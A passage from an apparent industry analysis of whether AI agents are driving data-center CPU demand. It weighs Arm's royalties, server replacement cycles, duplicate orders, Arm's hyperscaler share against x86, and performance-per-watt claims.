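Data center royalties doubled from a year earlier, but total royalties rose by only about $50 million. Arm described royalties from phones, PCs and similar devices as roughly flat, which suggests that data center royalties were below $200 million for the quarter. Arm also collects a higher royalty per chip on its newer designs, so the number of data center chips may have risen less than the royalties did.

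### Other reasons to buy CPUs

Data center operators might buy more CPUs in 2026 even without agentic AI, simply to replace old servers. Awad told investors that data centers typically replace their chips after about five years. Servers from 2021 are now reaching that age, and CPUs accounted for 74% of spending on data center computing chips in 2021, according to Bank of America. Some operators may also have postponed replacements while they spent heavily on accelerators, which would make their later purchases larger.

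A replacement wave can raise revenue while reducing the number of servers, because newer chips have more cores and usually cost more. Replacing servers also frees power for accelerators, so AI might be the reason an operator replaces a server even if no agent ever runs on the new one.

Ordinary cloud software is another source of demand. In November 2025, Arm said that Google had moved more than 30,000 applications, including Gmail and YouTube, to Arm CPUs and planned to move most of its 100,000 or more. Google needs CPUs for these services whether or not anyone uses agents. Moving them to Arm increases Arm's sales but not necessarily the total number of CPUs, because most of the applications previously ran on x86.

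Neither explanation easily accounts for the sudden rise in sales. Ordinary cloud use usually grows fairly steadily, and operators can spread replacements over several years. Intel's jump to 59% growth fits a new source of demand better, and agents came into wide use at about the right time. But the boom in accelerators, which need CPUs for head nodes, happened at the same time, so sales totals can't be used to separate these causes.

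Duplicate orders could make demand look larger than it is. When chips are scarce, a customer that needs 10,000 may order that many from each of two suppliers and cancel whichever order arrives later. Both suppliers then report strong demand. Haas said in July that rivals with their own factories had been unable to meet demand, so some customers may have turned to Arm because they could not get enough chips elsewhere. The doubling of Arm's demand in about six weeks could reflect either duplicate orders or a sudden need for agents.

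Duplicate orders are less likely in Arm's case because a company that runs only x86 programs has to move and test its code before it can replace a missing Xeon with an AGI CPU. Customers such as Meta that already run their software on both architectures can switch more easily. The more expensive the purchase orders announced in November are to cancel, the more they reduce the concern. The clearest evidence will come when supply improves, because customers will then start to cancel any duplicate orders.

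### Arm against x86

The last of Haas's four claims is that Arm designs will get a good part of the new business. They already get a good part of the business at hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. According to 凤凰网, Arm says its share of servers at the top hyperscalers rose from 15% in 2024 to more than 50% in 2025, and it expects more than 60% by the end of 2026.

The timing suggests that agents were not the main cause of the gain. Most of it came in 2025, before Haas, Su and others described a surge in CPU demand, and Arm expects a much smaller gain in 2026. Nvidia's GPU systems contributed, and so did Amazon, Google and Microsoft by moving ordinary cloud services to their own Arm chips.

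Sales of x86 CPUs can grow even as Arm's share rises. If hyperscalers bought 100 CPUs one year and 160 the next, while Arm's share went from 50% to 60%, purchases of Arm CPUs would rise from 50 to 96 and purchases of x86 CPUs from 50 to 64. Intel's growth in the second quarter suggests that something similar is happening. Arm's figures also exclude companies that buy servers for their own offices and data centers, where x86 is much stronger.

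To support his case on performance per watt, Haas told Thompson that Amazon had advertised an advantage of 40% to 50%, that Microsoft, Google and Nvidia had made the same case, and that a twofold advantage was "pretty undeniable". The twofold figure matches the top of Amazon's range only if 50% means half the power for the same work. If it means 50% more work for the same power, the advantage is only 1.5 times. All of the figures come from companies that sell or rent out Arm CPUs.

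Comparisons with x86 can go out of date before Arm's AGI CPU reaches customers. In November, Arm confirmed that the Signal65 test, in which its chip scored nearly twice the performance per rack, used the AMD generation before Venice. That older chip, the EPYC 9755, has 128 cores, while Venice has up to 256. The AGI CPU's 20% lead over the EPYC 9755 is therefore unlikely to hold against Venice in a comparison of single processors. Arm could still lead per watt if Venice uses much more power, and that is the comparison customers will care about when Arm makes its first commercial deliveries in early 2027.

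For some time, success with licensees may matter more to Arm than success with the AGI CPU. Arm expects a gross margin of about 30% to 40% on the AGI CPU, its first chip, compared with an adjusted gross margin of about 98% for the whole company. At 35%, $2 billion of sales over two years would yield $700 million of gross profit, about as much as Arm collects in royalties in a quarter. Qualcomm's planned Arm-based CPU for AI data centers would add to those royalties.

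Older software is the main obstacle outside the big cloud companies. Haas told investors that it keeps Arm out of large parts of the corporate market, though he thought this could change within a few years. SAP, a promising early case, runs its HANA database on Amazon's Arm servers and, according to Haas, wants to use Arm on its own premises too. Amazon doesn't sell its Graviton chips to other companies, so SAP needed a processor it could buy. Awad said well over 10,000 cloud customers already use Arm CPUs and could be in a similar position.

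Thompson suggested that agents might avoid the problem because their software is relatively new and mostly runs on Linux, in containers. That is true of the agents, but not always of the programs they work on. A coding agent that repairs a ten-year-old payroll system has to run that system in its sandbox. If the system depends on a component that exists only for x86, the sandbox needs an x86 CPU or an emulator, which is usually slower. Arm is a much better fit for agents that build new cloud services. An operator that rents sandboxes to varied customers will probably need both architectures.
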